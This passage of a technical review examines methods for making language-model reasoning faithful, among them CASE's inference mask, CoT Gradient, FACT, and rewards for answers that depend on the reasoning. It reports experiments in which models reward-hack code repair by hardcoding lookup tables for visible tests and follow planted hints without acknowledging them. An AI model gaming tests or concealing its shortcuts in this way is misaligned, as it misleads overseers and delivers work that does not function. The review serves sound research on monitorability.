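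In a pilot on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the team swapped verbs in the passage the model had to complete, such as "enters" for "exits". These swaps changed the question rather than the reasoning, so the rise in sensitivity from 12.1% to 37.5% does not show whether answers depend on C.

The paper's figures also need independent confirmation. It reports 75.4% on GSM8K for Llama 2 7B after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Paul and colleagues got 17.8% from the same base model. It also reports the sensitivity of what appears to be the same fine-tuned 13B model as both 22.4% and 15.7%, and the claimed gain of up to 70 points depends on the lower value. A revision from January 2026, retitled *Causal Consistency Regularization*, keeps that claim and recommends the method for mathematics, formal logic and code, where a program can verify that an edit breaks the argument.

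### One question in four versions

CASE combines several of these ideas in one model. Wang and colleagues start with a standard dataset of questions, reasoning and correct answers, then derive three others from it by changing the reasoning, biasing the question or emptying it. The table shows one ARC-Challenge question in all four datasets. The question is which change in Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle, and the options are (A) deposition of sediments, (B) uplifting of a mountain, (C) formation of ocean trenches and (D) movement of tectonic plates. The two lines of reasoning are invented for illustration.

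| Dataset | Question | Reasoning | Target answer | Loss covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unchanged | Rain and rivers wear away rock and drop the sediment elsewhere | (A) | Reasoning and answer |
| Reasoning changed | Unchanged | Water seeps into faults and makes the plates slide | (D) | Answer only |
| Question biased | Adds that an MIT professor believes the answer is (C) | Same as standard | (A) | Answer only |
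| Question emptied | Only the four options remain | Same as standard | (A) | Answer only |

With Y′ for the answer that the changed reasoning C′ supports, the training loss is the sum of five terms, each averaged over its dataset:

−ln p(C | Q) − ln p(Y | Q, C) − ln p(Y′ | Q, C′) − ln p(Y | biased Q, C) − ln p(Y | empty Q, C)

In the second and third terms, a model that ignores the reasoning can do no better than assign 50% probability each to (A) and (D), which gives a loss of 0.69 per example, while a model that uses the reasoning can bring both losses close to zero. The fourth term penalises the model for giving the professor's answer when the reasoning supports a different one, and the last trains it to answer from the reasoning and options alone.

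The loss is restricted to answer tokens in the three derived datasets because the second dataset would otherwise teach the model to write faulty reasoning about geology. But this also means that the biased questions teach the model nothing about how to write its reasoning. A professor's opinion could still steer the reasoning towards (C) without any mention of the professor, and the model would then answer (C). Wang and colleagues did not run a hint test, so their results don't show whether this happens.

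DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the reasoning for both the standard and counterfactual datasets, and the team kept only the standard examples with correct answers. As a check, GPT-5.5 read the question and reasoning in 500 examples from each of these two datasets for every benchmark and reached the intended answer at least 99% of the time.

### What the mask hides

Training makes the model less likely to use the question but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Wang and colleagues therefore add a mask at inference, unlike methods that apply one during reinforcement learning. The model reads the question normally while it reasons, and the mask then stops answer tokens from attending to question tokens. Some information about the question can still reach the answer through the internal vectors at the reasoning tokens.

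The mask also leaves part of the prompt visible. In multiple-choice tasks, the answer tokens can still attend to the options, since the model could not otherwise match its conclusion to a letter. The options in the water-cycle question reveal that the topic is geology, but not what the question is. True-or-false tasks are harder to divide because the question is itself the claim to be judged. Wang and colleagues say that they keep the claim visible, but their setting masks 80% of the question's tokens. On StrategyQA, CASE therefore limits how much the answer can draw directly on the question but does not prevent it.

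### Accuracy on twelve combinations

Wang and colleagues tested CASE on three models and four benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. Their combined faithfulness score is the geometric mean of four measures:

combined = (filler × early answering × indirect effect × (1 − direct effect))^(1/4)

These are the familiar tests, except that the indirect and direct effects are shares of changed answers rather than differences in accuracy. The table gives the figure for the untrained model first, then the figure for CASE.

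| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Combined score | Direct effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 92.2 → 94.4 | 0.165 → 0.646 | 35.8 → 0.2 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 86.2 → 86.8 | 0.297 → 0.650 | 32.4 → 0.8 |
| | StrategyQA | 60.8 → 76.6 | 0.543 → 0.723 | 38.2 → 48.0 |
| | LogiQA | 45.0 → 52.8 | 0.563 → 0.700 | 10.4 → 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Easy | 96.4 → 96.6 | 0.279 → 0.637 | 40.4 → 0.8 |
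| | ARC-Challenge | 91.8 → 90.8 | 0.332 → 0.611 | 38.2 → 2.8 |
| | StrategyQA | 74.0 → 78.2 | 0.598 → 0.700 | 19.8 → 36.6 |
| | LogiQA | 52.0 → 54.6 | 0.542 → 0.708 | 20.2 → 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ARC-Easy | 85.6 → 87.4 | 0.401 → 0.674 | 42.6 → 1.4 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 72.8 → 74.8 | 0.467 → 0.688 | 41.0 → 4.4 |
| | StrategyQA | 60.8 → 62.8 | 0.631 → 0.727 | 22.4 → 17.8 |
| | LogiQA | 26.0 → 42.8 | 0.692 → 0.759 | 41.4 → 18.0 |

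The baselines were the untrained model, FRODO, FoCus (which trains a model to pick out a problem's conditions before reasoning), and the version of Ley and colleagues' fine-tuning that uses all correct chains without selecting for faithfulness. CASE had the highest combined score in all 12 settings, on average 37% above the best baseline. Its mean accuracy was 74.88%, compared with a mean of 74.80% for the most accurate baseline in each setting.

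That near-tie depends heavily on one result. CASE trailed the best baseline in seven settings, by at most two points, and its largest lead was 4.8 points, for Llama on StrategyQA. Wang and colleagues had tried 11 masking ratios for this model and benchmark, apparently on the same 500 questions, and chose the most accurate, 80%. Ratios of 70% and 90% gave 73.0% and 73.8%, so the 76.6% at 80% probably includes some luck. Replacing it with the average of those two results would lower CASE's overall mean to about 74.6%, which is still close.

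Training on correct reasoning can raise accuracy by itself, so the fairest way to estimate the accuracy loss is to compare CASE with the same trained model without the mask. The results for Llama on ARC-Challenge cover all four combinations of training and masking.

| | Accuracy (%) | Filler (%) | Early answering | Indirect effect (%) | Direct effect (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
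| Untrained | 86.2 | 13.6 | 0.087 | 97.2 | 32.4 | 0.297 |
| Training alone | 88.8 | 14.0 | 0.092 | 99.8 | 18.8 | 0.320 |
| Mask alone | 84.4 | 56.0 | 0.295 | 97.8 | 2.8 | 0.630 |
| Both | 86.8 | 62.4 | 0.292 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 0.650 |

Here the mask lowers accuracy by about two points with or without the training. CASE beats the untrained model only because training adds slightly more than the mask removes, and with 500 questions even these differences could be due to chance. Training alone averages 74.93% across all 12 settings, and adding the mask lowers that by 0.05 points. The mask lowers average accuracy on the two ARC benchmarks by about one point, but gains on StrategyQA offset this.

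Training to answer without the question seems to matter most for the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Before this training, masking the question lowered the model's accuracy by 4.8 points on ARC-Easy and 6.2 points on ARC-Challenge. After it, masking lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on ARC-Easy and did not lower it on ARC-Challenge.

### How the mask produces the scores

The ablation also shows that the mask produces nearly all of the improvement in the combined score. Three of the four measures respond to the mask almost by definition, which makes this result less impressive.

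The filler test replaces the reasoning with dots. If the question is also masked, the answer tokens can attend to little more than the options and the dots. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random would then change its answer 75% of the time, regardless of how well it normally used its reasoning. CASE's rates on ARC-Challenge were between 53% and 70%. Early answering has the same weakness at the start of the chain, where the model has neither the question nor any reasoning. The direct effect measures how the answer responds to a new question, which the mask hides from the answer tokens.

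Viteri and colleagues' damage tests had a similar problem. The mask works as its designers intended, and a developer may want it for that reason. But high scores on these measures mostly confirm that the mask is switched on, and they do not show that the reasoning has become more informative.

The indirect effect is not automatic in this way, but it leaves little room for improvement on most benchmarks. It was already 97.2% for the untrained Llama on ARC-Challenge. Wang and colleagues also used the same model and prompt to write counterfactual reasoning for this test and the training data, so the test covers the kind of change used in training, as with the edited plus and minus signs.

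Training without the mask better shows the effect of the data. It lowered the direct effect and raised the indirect effect in all 12 settings. But the trained model's combined score was lower than the untrained model's in seven of them, mainly because its answers changed less often when dots replaced the reasoning. For Qwen on ARC-Easy, the rate of changed answers fell from 54.2% to 4.4%. The trained model apparently follows its reasoning more closely when it has some and answers from the question when it has none. Answering from the question in that case is sensible, but it scores as unfaithful on the filler test.

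### Where the measures disagree

The mask works least well on StrategyQA. After CASE, the direct effect increased from 38.2% to 48.0% for Llama and from 19.8% to 36.6% for Qwen, so changing the question altered more answers than before. Training alone lowered the direct effect on all three models, to 22.6% for Llama, 17.2% for Qwen and 8.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, but adding the mask more than doubled each of these rates.

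The combined score rose anyway because the filler and early-answering scores improved. As Wang and colleagues masked more of each question for Llama, from none to all of it, the filler score rose from 32.6% to 95.0%, the direct effect rose from 22.6% to 65.0%, and the indirect effect fell from 99.2% to 74.6%. The answer depended more on the reasoning according to the filler and early-answering scores, but less according to the direct and indirect effects.

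Unstable answers could explain much of this. A model without access to the claim it has to judge may switch between true and false, and every switch counts as dependence in the filler test and as a shortcut in the question-swapping test. But random guessing between two answers would change only half of them, and CASE's filler score for Qwen was 99.8%, so nearly every reply must have been either the opposite of the original or invalid. Invalid replies seem more likely, in which case the test mostly measured failure to answer.

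### Deleting the question instead

Wang and colleagues also kept CASE's training but deleted the question instead of masking it. Accuracy was slightly lower, and the combined score fell from 0.646 to 0.374 on ARC-Easy and from 0.650 to 0.444 on ARC-Challenge. They conclude that masking works better because it preserves the internal vectors at the reasoning tokens.

Yet deletion is the stricter bottleneck, so a sound measure of dependence should not score it so far below masking. The results are especially odd when dots replace the reasoning. Llama still repeated its original answer on 63% of ARC-Easy questions when the question was deleted, but on only 36% when it was masked, even though the same options were visible in both cases. Either masking disrupts the model in some way that deletion does not, or some of the question remained available during the deletion tests. The second would also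 explain why changing a supposedly deleted question altered a fifth of the answers, and it would make the accuracy figures for deletion less reliable.

### Transfer to other datasets

Wang and colleagues tested whether the improvement carries over to other datasets by training on ARC-Challenge and testing on OpenBookQA, then training on StrategyQA and testing on ARC-Easy. Across the three models, CASE's combined score averaged 0.650, compared with 0.366 for the untrained models. None of the other training methods beat the untrained average. Accuracy barely changed, at 86.1% for CASE and 85.9% for the untrained models.

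A mask works on any dataset, so untrained models with the mask are a better comparison than untrained models without it. On ARC-Easy, Llama with the mask and no training had a combined score of 0.627 and an accuracy of 93.4%. Training on StrategyQA did not help, as the masked model's score fell to 0.614 and its accuracy to 91.2%. The same training did help DeepSeek-R1-Distill, raising its score from 0.647 to 0.696 and its accuracy from 80.8% to 85.2%.

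### The reasoning that CASE produces

Wang and colleagues checked the quality of their training data but did not measure the quality of the trained models' reasoning, giving two examples instead. On the water-cycle question, the untrained Llama linked the water cycle to erosion and erosion to tectonic plates, then chose (D). With CASE, the model first wrote that the most direct relation is the movement of water itself, which is not an option. It then named deposition of sediments as a result of erosion and chose (A).

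In the second example, the question is what students could learn just by looking at two fossils from different rock layers. The model trained with FoCus wrote that students could find the fossils' relative age but not their exact age, then chose "the exact age of the fossils". CASE's reasoning mentioned both the time period and the environment in which the organisms lived, and the model chose the environment. That reasoning includes the right answer but does not explain why the model chose it over the time period.

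## Restricting what reinforcement learning can reinforce

CASE and the other supervised methods need suitable reasoning to train on, and a stronger model often has to write it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, but an outcome reward gives a shortcut as much credit as real reasoning. Jia and colleagues wanted to keep the outcome reward while making the shortcut harder to reinforce. Their four methods change only how GRPO updates the model's parameters, leaving its sampling, rewards and advantages as they are. None needs a second model to judge the reasoning.

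At that stage, the software feeds each sampled response back through the network to compute the probability of every token, which is the forward pass. It then works backwards through the same computation to find how each parameter affected those probabilities, which is the backward pass. Leaving aside GRPO's limits on the size of each step, the loss for a response with advantage a is

−a · [ln p(C | Q) + ln p(A | Q, C)]

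When a is positive, lowering the loss makes both the reasoning and the answer more probable. The second term causes a problem if the answer tokens got their information from Q, because the update then strengthens the attention that carried that information.

### Four changes to the update

The *update mask* blocks that attention during the forward pass. With z_ij for the score that token i gives token j before the scores become weights, the rule is

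z_ij ← −∞ for every i in A and j in Q

The second term of the loss then becomes ln p(A | S), where S is again the vectors at the reasoning tokens, so the loss can fall only if those vectors contain the information needed to produce the answer. The vectors may contain more information than the reasoning text, as with the mask that Wang and colleagues used. The update mask also creates a mismatch between the probabilities the masked pass assigns to the answer and those the model used when writing it, because the model could see the question when it wrote the response.

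The *gradient mask* avoids the mismatch by leaving the forward pass unchanged. It replaces each score z_ij between an answer token and a question token with sg(z_ij). The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the score's value but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The answer tokens can still attend to the question, but no gradient passes through these scores to strengthen those connections. Other parameters can still adapt to the information that arrives through those connections.

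*CoT Gradient* restricts which positions in the text can change the weights. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply an input X by a matrix of weights W and may add a constant b. With m equal to 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere, each layer computes

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The two products add up to XW, so the output is the same as before, but only the first product can change W.

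A weight's gradient is a sum over positions, where each position contributes its input times the error signal that reaches it. In an invented example, the question contributes 1.0 to one weight's gradient, the reasoning contributes −1.0 and the answer contributes 0.6. An ordinary update adds these to get 0.6 and lowers the weight. CoT Gradient keeps only the −1.0 from the reasoning, so it raises the weight.

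Under CoT Gradient, the loss on the answer still trains the model, because its error signal flows back through attention to the reasoning tokens. But the signal no longer directly trains the answer tokens' attention to the question. The attention score between an answer token and a question token is the product of a query vector, computed at the answer token, and a key vector, computed at the question token, and neither position can now change the weights that produced its vector. The network uses the same weights at every position, however, so whatever it learns from the reasoning tokens also changes how answer tokens attend to the question. The model can therefore still learn to answer from the question without using the reasoning, though training no longer reinforces that shortcut directly.

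The fourth method, *FACT* (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training), makes the question less reliable. It computes which small change to the question's vectors would increase the loss most,

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

where the gradient is taken with respect to those vectors. Each number in them then moves up or down by ε, whichever direction raises the loss. With the ε of 0.05 that Jia and colleagues used for their smaller models, a value of 0.30 becomes 0.35 or 0.25. The model then trains on the same response with the disturbed question. The noise also reaches the vectors at the reasoning tokens, since these attend to the question, but it leaves the words of C intact, so an answer that relies on those words should suffer less than one that relies on Q.

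### Computing costs

In the table, s is the length of the whole text in tokens, p the length of the question, d the width of the network, L the number of layers and h the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation in each layer). FACT applies its noise at layer ℓ.

| Method | What it changes | Extra computation | Extra memory | Works with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
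| Update mask | Forward pass | s²hL | s²hL | No |
| Gradient mask | Backward pass | s²hL | s²hL | No |
| CoT Gradient | Backward pass | sd²L | sdL | Yes |
| FACT | Question's vectors | (L − ℓ)sd² | pd | Yes |

FlashAttention, the standard software for computing attention, works through the scores in small tiles and never stores the full table, but it supports only a few masks. Without FlashAttention, memory grows with the square of the sequence length. In the study's largest maths experiment, a question and response could run to about 11,000 tokens. The model used there has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so storing every score would take about 190 gigabytes (95 billion scores at two bytes each). Jia and colleagues judged both masks infeasible at that scale.

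This obstacle is partly a software problem. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that turns a few lines of code describing a mask into a program whose speed is competitive with handwritten ones. *CompileMask* (2026) reports running custom masks up to 3.3 times faster still. The update mask should suit such tools because it hides one solid block of scores. The gradient mask is harder to support because it needs different rules for the forward and backward passes.

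### Measuring where the answer comes from

To see whether training had changed the route, Jia and colleagues used two families of measures alongside the entropy H(A | C). The KL measures compare the model's usual answer probabilities with those it gives when a mask blocks one source:

KL direct effect = KL( p(A | Q, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL necessity = KL( p(A | Q, C) ‖ p(A | Q) )

If a model is faithful, its answer should change little when the question is hidden (a small direct effect) and a lot when the reasoning is hidden (a large necessity).

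The gradient measures block nothing. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the input vector of token t, which indicates how strongly a tiny change to that token would affect the answer. The gradient direct effect is the question's share of the total,

(sum of g_t over Q) / (sum of g_t over Q, C and A)

and the gradient necessity is the same fraction with C in the numerator. If the sums are 3 for the question, 5 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer, the two measures are 0.3 and 0.5.

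Jia and colleagues checked all of these measures on the two models they had compared in hint tests, where Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints far more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models judged the reasoning. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen ahead. Only KL necessity got the order wrong, ranking DeepSeek ahead.

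Jia and colleagues conclude that KL necessity is biased, but it may instead have correctly measured something else. These questions all contained a hint that pulled the model towards an answer, so a model that loses access to its reasoning can follow the hint. Its answer then barely changes, even if it used the reasoning when it was available. The check is also weak evidence because it compares only one pair of models, which a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking correctly.

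The KL direct effect is unreliable for very confident models. Suppose that hiding the question swaps the probabilities of two answers. The divergence is 0.34 if the probabilities were 70% and 30%, but 6.9 if they were 99.9% and 0.1%, although the preferred answer changes in both cases. On a model trained for code repair, the KL direct effect rose and fell with the model's confidence, while the gradient direct effect varied much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

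The gradient measures also have weaknesses. They add up contributions over tokens, so longer reasoning can raise the gradient necessity just by having more tokens. The question's share includes influence that passes through the vectors at the reasoning tokens, so it doesn't measure only direct influence. The measures also describe how the answer responds to tiny changes, not to a different argument. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses "saliency" to mean the measurable influence of reasoning tokens on the answer, and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

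These results are more informative than CASE's scores in one respect, because Jia and colleagues computed the gradient measures with the question fully visible. A better score therefore can't come from masking the question during measurement.

### Three experiments, three outcomes

Changing the update could make a model use a shortcut less, show the shortcut more often in its reasoning, or solve more of the underlying problems. In the experiments, it mostly made models show the shortcut more often.

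| Experiment | Used the shortcut less | Showed it more in the reasoning | Solved the task better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted arithmetic, 1 billion parameters | CoT Gradient, partly | All four methods | CoT Gradient, on problems with wrong hints |
| Code repair, 4 and 12 billion | No | CoT Gradient, update mask and FACT | No |
| DAPO-Math, 7 billion (CoT Gradient only) | No | Yes | No, but no worse |

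### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

The arithmetic experiment used Google's Gemma 3 1B on multiplication and division problems, with the Stanford professor's guesses correct 75% of the time. Ordinary training and most of the interventions levelled off near 75% accuracy, as expected of models that copy the guess. The ordinarily trained model's reasoning seldom mentioned the guesses it had learned to follow, while all four interventions made such mentions substantially more common. The model trained with CoT Gradient also solved many more of the problems where the guess was wrong.

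The reasoning counts as "mentioning" the guess if it contains the guessed number. When the guess is correct, a model that solves the problem without using the guess will still write that number. The increase therefore shows that the number given as the answer appeared in the reasoning more often, but not that the model attributed it to the professor. Chua and Evans, by contrast, did not count repeating a cue as acknowledging it.

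A second test looked at influence instead of wording. Jia and colleagues altered the guessed number in one place at a time, either in the question or in the reasoning, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random. They measured how far each change shifted the answer probabilities and combined the two shifts, K_C for the reasoning and K_Q for the question, into one score:

(K_C − K_Q) / (K_C + K_Q)

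The score runs from −1, where only the copy in the question matters, to 1, where only the copy in the reasoning matters. For example, a shift of 0.3 from the copy in the reasoning and 0.1 from the copy in the question would give a score of 0.5. Ordinary training pushed the score further and further below zero, while CoT Gradient and the two masks kept it near or above zero. FACT also improved on ordinary training, but less consistently.

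This is the study's best evidence that the reasoning gained influence, because merely adding the number to the text would not have changed the score this way. But a score near zero means the two copies matter about equally, so the models with the better scores were still influenced by the guess in the question.

### Code repair with visible tests

In the second experiment, the model receives a faulty program and some tests, and has to return a corrected version. The reward depends only on those visible tests, so instead of fixing the program, the model can earn the reward by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. Hidden tests check whether the program works.

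Every version of Gemma 3 4B learned to cheat, with or without an intervention. The pass rate on visible tests quickly approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%, and lookup tables became more common during training. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the model almost never wrote about the lookup table in its reasoning before using it. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the table appear in the reasoning much more often, and CoT Gradient was the most stable of the three.

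In one example, the models had to write a program that checks whether a small grid occurs inside a larger one, and the prompt included an instruction not to hardcode the test inputs. In its reasoning, the ordinarily trained model went through a repetitive list of edge cases and recommended sliding the small grid across the large one, but it then returned a lookup table covering the tests. The models trained with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT returned much the same table, but they had already written it out in their reasoning.

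None of those three called the table cheating, and the reasoning introduced it as a corrected version of the program. The main measure counts a solution as disclosed if lookup code appears in the reasoning, so a rough draft of the final answer is enough to qualify. Jia and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the reasoning explicitly revealed the shortcut, and the results showed the same pattern. With CoT Gradient, the judge found the shortcut in the reasoning behind nearly all the hacked solutions.

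The update mask may explain the drafts. A lookup table has to reproduce the test inputs exactly, and those inputs are in the question. If answer tokens can't attend to the question during the update, the table becomes probable only when the reasoning already contains a copy of it. With the gradient mask, answer tokens can still attend to the question in the forward pass, so the model can copy the inputs from there without first writing the table in its reasoning. Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

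Drafting the code in the reasoning and copying it into the answer would also account for some of the improvement in the other measures. CoT Gradient achieved the lowest H(A | C), but any reader can predict the answer once the reasoning contains the finished code. The update mask and FACT had the highest gradient necessity, as expected if answers are copied from a draft. The answers do depend more on the reasoning, but this is weaker evidence about whether the reasoning explains why the model chose to cheat.

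A developer hardly needs the reasoning to spot the shortcut in this task, since the lookup table is visible in the submitted program. The result matters more for shortcuts that leave no trace in the answer, such as following a hint. It also held for a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, where the table was again missing from the reasoning under ordinary training and the gradient mask but appeared under the other three methods.

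### Maths training without hints

In the first two experiments, the shortcut was available during training. In the third, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of general maths problems, with no hints. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient.

Without hints, the two models were equally accurate throughout training. This comparison measures any loss of accuracy more fairly than most in this field, because both models started from the same network, trained on the same problems and received the same kind of reward. On 1,000 problems, a difference of one or two points could still go unnoticed.

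Both models followed wrong hints about equally often, so CoT Gradient gave no protection against a cue that was absent from training. In the reasoning behind those answers, explicit and implicit acknowledgements of the hints both became less frequent as ordinary training went on. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgements held steady and implicit ones rose to about 90%.

The 90% figure may make the method look better than it is. If an implicit acknowledgement again means that the reasoning contains the hinted value, a response that follows a hint will count whenever its reasoning states its final answer. The explicit rate is better evidence, and it shows that CoT Gradient prevented a decline. The gradient and entropy measures also favoured CoT Gradient, including among responses that had followed a hint.

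Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, offer indirect support for the finding on accuracy. Their method also concentrates learning on the reasoning, but more bluntly, by dropping the final answer's tokens from the main part of the loss. (In CoT Gradient, the answer's loss still counts, but it can change the weights only through the reasoning tokens.) Averaged over nine benchmarks, their method came within a point of ordinary training with correct answers on all three models:

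| Model | Correct-answer reward, ordinary update (%) | Voting reward, answer tokens dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.55 | 35.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.53 | 31.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.90 | 43.25 |

The two columns differ in their rewards as well as their updates. Ye and colleagues rewarded responses according to how common their answer was among the model's own attempts, without using correct answers. A model can score well on that reward by making one popular answer more and more probable, until it gives the same answer to every question. Dropping the answer tokens prevented this collapse, and putting them back lowered the averages by 0.5 to 1.1 points. An outcome reward based on correct answers does not encourage this collapse in the same way, so the benefit may not carry over. Ye and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

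### What the study leaves open

CoT Gradient is the most promising of the four methods. It was the only one to improve accuracy on problems with wrong guesses, it was the most stable in code repair, and it ran at the largest maths setting. It is the only one with a result on DAPO-Math. FACT's effect on accuracy in ordinary maths is unknown, although the compute it needs would not have ruled out a test.

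All the models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and each run fitted on one machine with four GPUs. Jia and colleagues call for tests with larger models, longer tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and shortcuts subtler than a professor's guess or a lookup table. They also warn that CoT Gradient and FACT may interact with a model's architecture, the length of its texts and the choice of optimiser. The paper does not mention repeating the training runs with different random seeds, although results can vary widely between runs, as they did for Viteri and colleagues.

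A model trained with CoT Gradient can still read the question when it answers, so nothing forces it to rely on its reasoning on a new kind of problem. Later training with ordinary updates might weaken any such reliance it had learned. A developer who wanted a guarantee could also mask or delete the question once the model starts to answer. The study did not try this, so it is unknown whether a model trained with CoT Gradient would lose less accuracy than an ordinary model when the question is hidden.

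## Rewarding answers that depend on the reasoning

Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how it updates the model. Other teams have done the reverse. They keep GRPO's ordinary update and add a second term to the reward, with a weight λ:

R = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + λ · (a score for dependence)

Unlike a bottleneck, the extra reward term leaves the shortcut open, but the model gets more reward when a test indicates that its answer relied on the reasoning. The model loses no information, which removes one cause of lower accuracy. The risk is that training tends to find the easiest way to score well on the test, which may not be to rely on the reasoning. A mask avoids this risk because it blocks the shortcut whatever the model writes.

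### What outcome rewards do by themselves

Adding a reward for answers that depend on the chain of thought is useful only if rewarding correct answers doesn't already produce that dependence. The evidence on this looks contradictory at first.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems in areas from code to legal decisions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. A case had to meet two conditions to count as faithful. The model's reasoning and answer had to agree with each other, both with and without the planted argument, unless the text openly explained a change of position. The planted argument also had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.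 In total, 49.7% of cases failed at least one condition.

To isolate the effect of training, the team compared versions of the same base model.

| Version | MiMo-7B, faithful (%) | Olmo-3-7B, faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32 | 50.93 |

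Reinforcement learning lowered the score by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other when it followed fine-tuning, but made almost no difference when applied directly to the base model.

Part of these drops may come from models getting better at recovering from errors, rather than from weaker dependence on their reasoning. Across all the models, most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the team planted the flawed argument. In a typical case, the model silently corrects itself: it starts from the flawed argument and ends at a different answer without mentioning what was wrong. Under the paper's formula, a model that openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer also fails, because neither of its conclusions has changed. A silent correction is still bad for a reader, who sees an argument for one answer followed by a different answer.

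Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that monitorability, which they define as how faithfully and informatively the reasoning reflects the model's internal computation, can rise early in training with outcome rewards, even though the reward does not target it. The rise depended strongly on the training data, and diverse data and instruction-following data were critical. Better reasoning performance did not imply better monitorability. They attribute the gains mainly to less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, not to stronger causal reliance on the reasoning.

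The two findings are compatible. Han and colleagues changed the reasoning and looked at what followed, while monitorability is about how much can be learned from the model's own reasoning. A model can become easier to read without relying more on its text. An early rise also fits Anthropic's experiment, in which mentions of hints increased at first and then levelled off.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured more directly how much answers depend on the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Dependence fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. On tasks where the reasoning ended up unused and uninformative, a model trained to answer immediately scored about five points higher on average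 than the one trained to reason. On the remaining tasks, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

The opposite happened on the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and the dependence measure rose from 0.23 to 0.51. Outcome rewards seem to increase dependence when the model needs written steps to find the answer, and to let it decline when the model doesn't.

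### Rewarding a change after truncation

Yu and colleagues then turned their two measures into rewards. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is a graded version of early answering. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer when the reasoning stops after k of its T tokens:

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and runs from 0 to 1 when expressed in bits. If the answer has a probability of 10% halfway through the reasoning and 90% at the end, that cut contributes 0.53. A fall from 90% to 10% would contribute the same amount. CIR therefore rewards any change, even when the later steps make the answer less likely.

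To compute *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), the software deletes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini's two answers match and 0 otherwise. A model in training could raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team also evaluated the trained models with a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question. The trained models' scores improved on this version too.

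Adding either reward generally improved both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward gave similar accuracy, although the model learned more slowly at first. The reasoning contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations, but its language became less varied.

Supervised examples had a larger effect on accuracy. On eight tasks where answers had largely stopped depending on the reasoning, the team fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 solutions, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. With larger sets, accuracy reached roughly 50–63% instead of about 30%. This method needs a stronger model to write the solutions, whereas the CIR reward needs only the model being trained.

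### Rewarding reasoning that other models can finish

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReMUL, a method that rewards a model for reasoning that leads other models to the same answer. A speaker model writes reasoning and an answer. ReMUL cuts the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each shortened version, along with the question, to three listener models from different developers. Each listener continues the reasoning to an answer. The speaker earns a point for every answer that matches its own, up to nine, whether or not that answer is correct.

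Because the listeners see the question, the reward is less closely tied to whether the answer depends on the reasoning. On an easy problem, all three could reach the speaker's answer without using its reasoning, and the speaker would get the full reward for text that made no difference. The reward is better at penalising reasoning that misleads other models.

The team trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 questions and tested it on four other benchmarks. The table gives unweighted averages over the four. AOC is again the area over the curve, and higher values indicate that answers depend more on the reasoning.

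| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hint acknowledged (%) | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Matching reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
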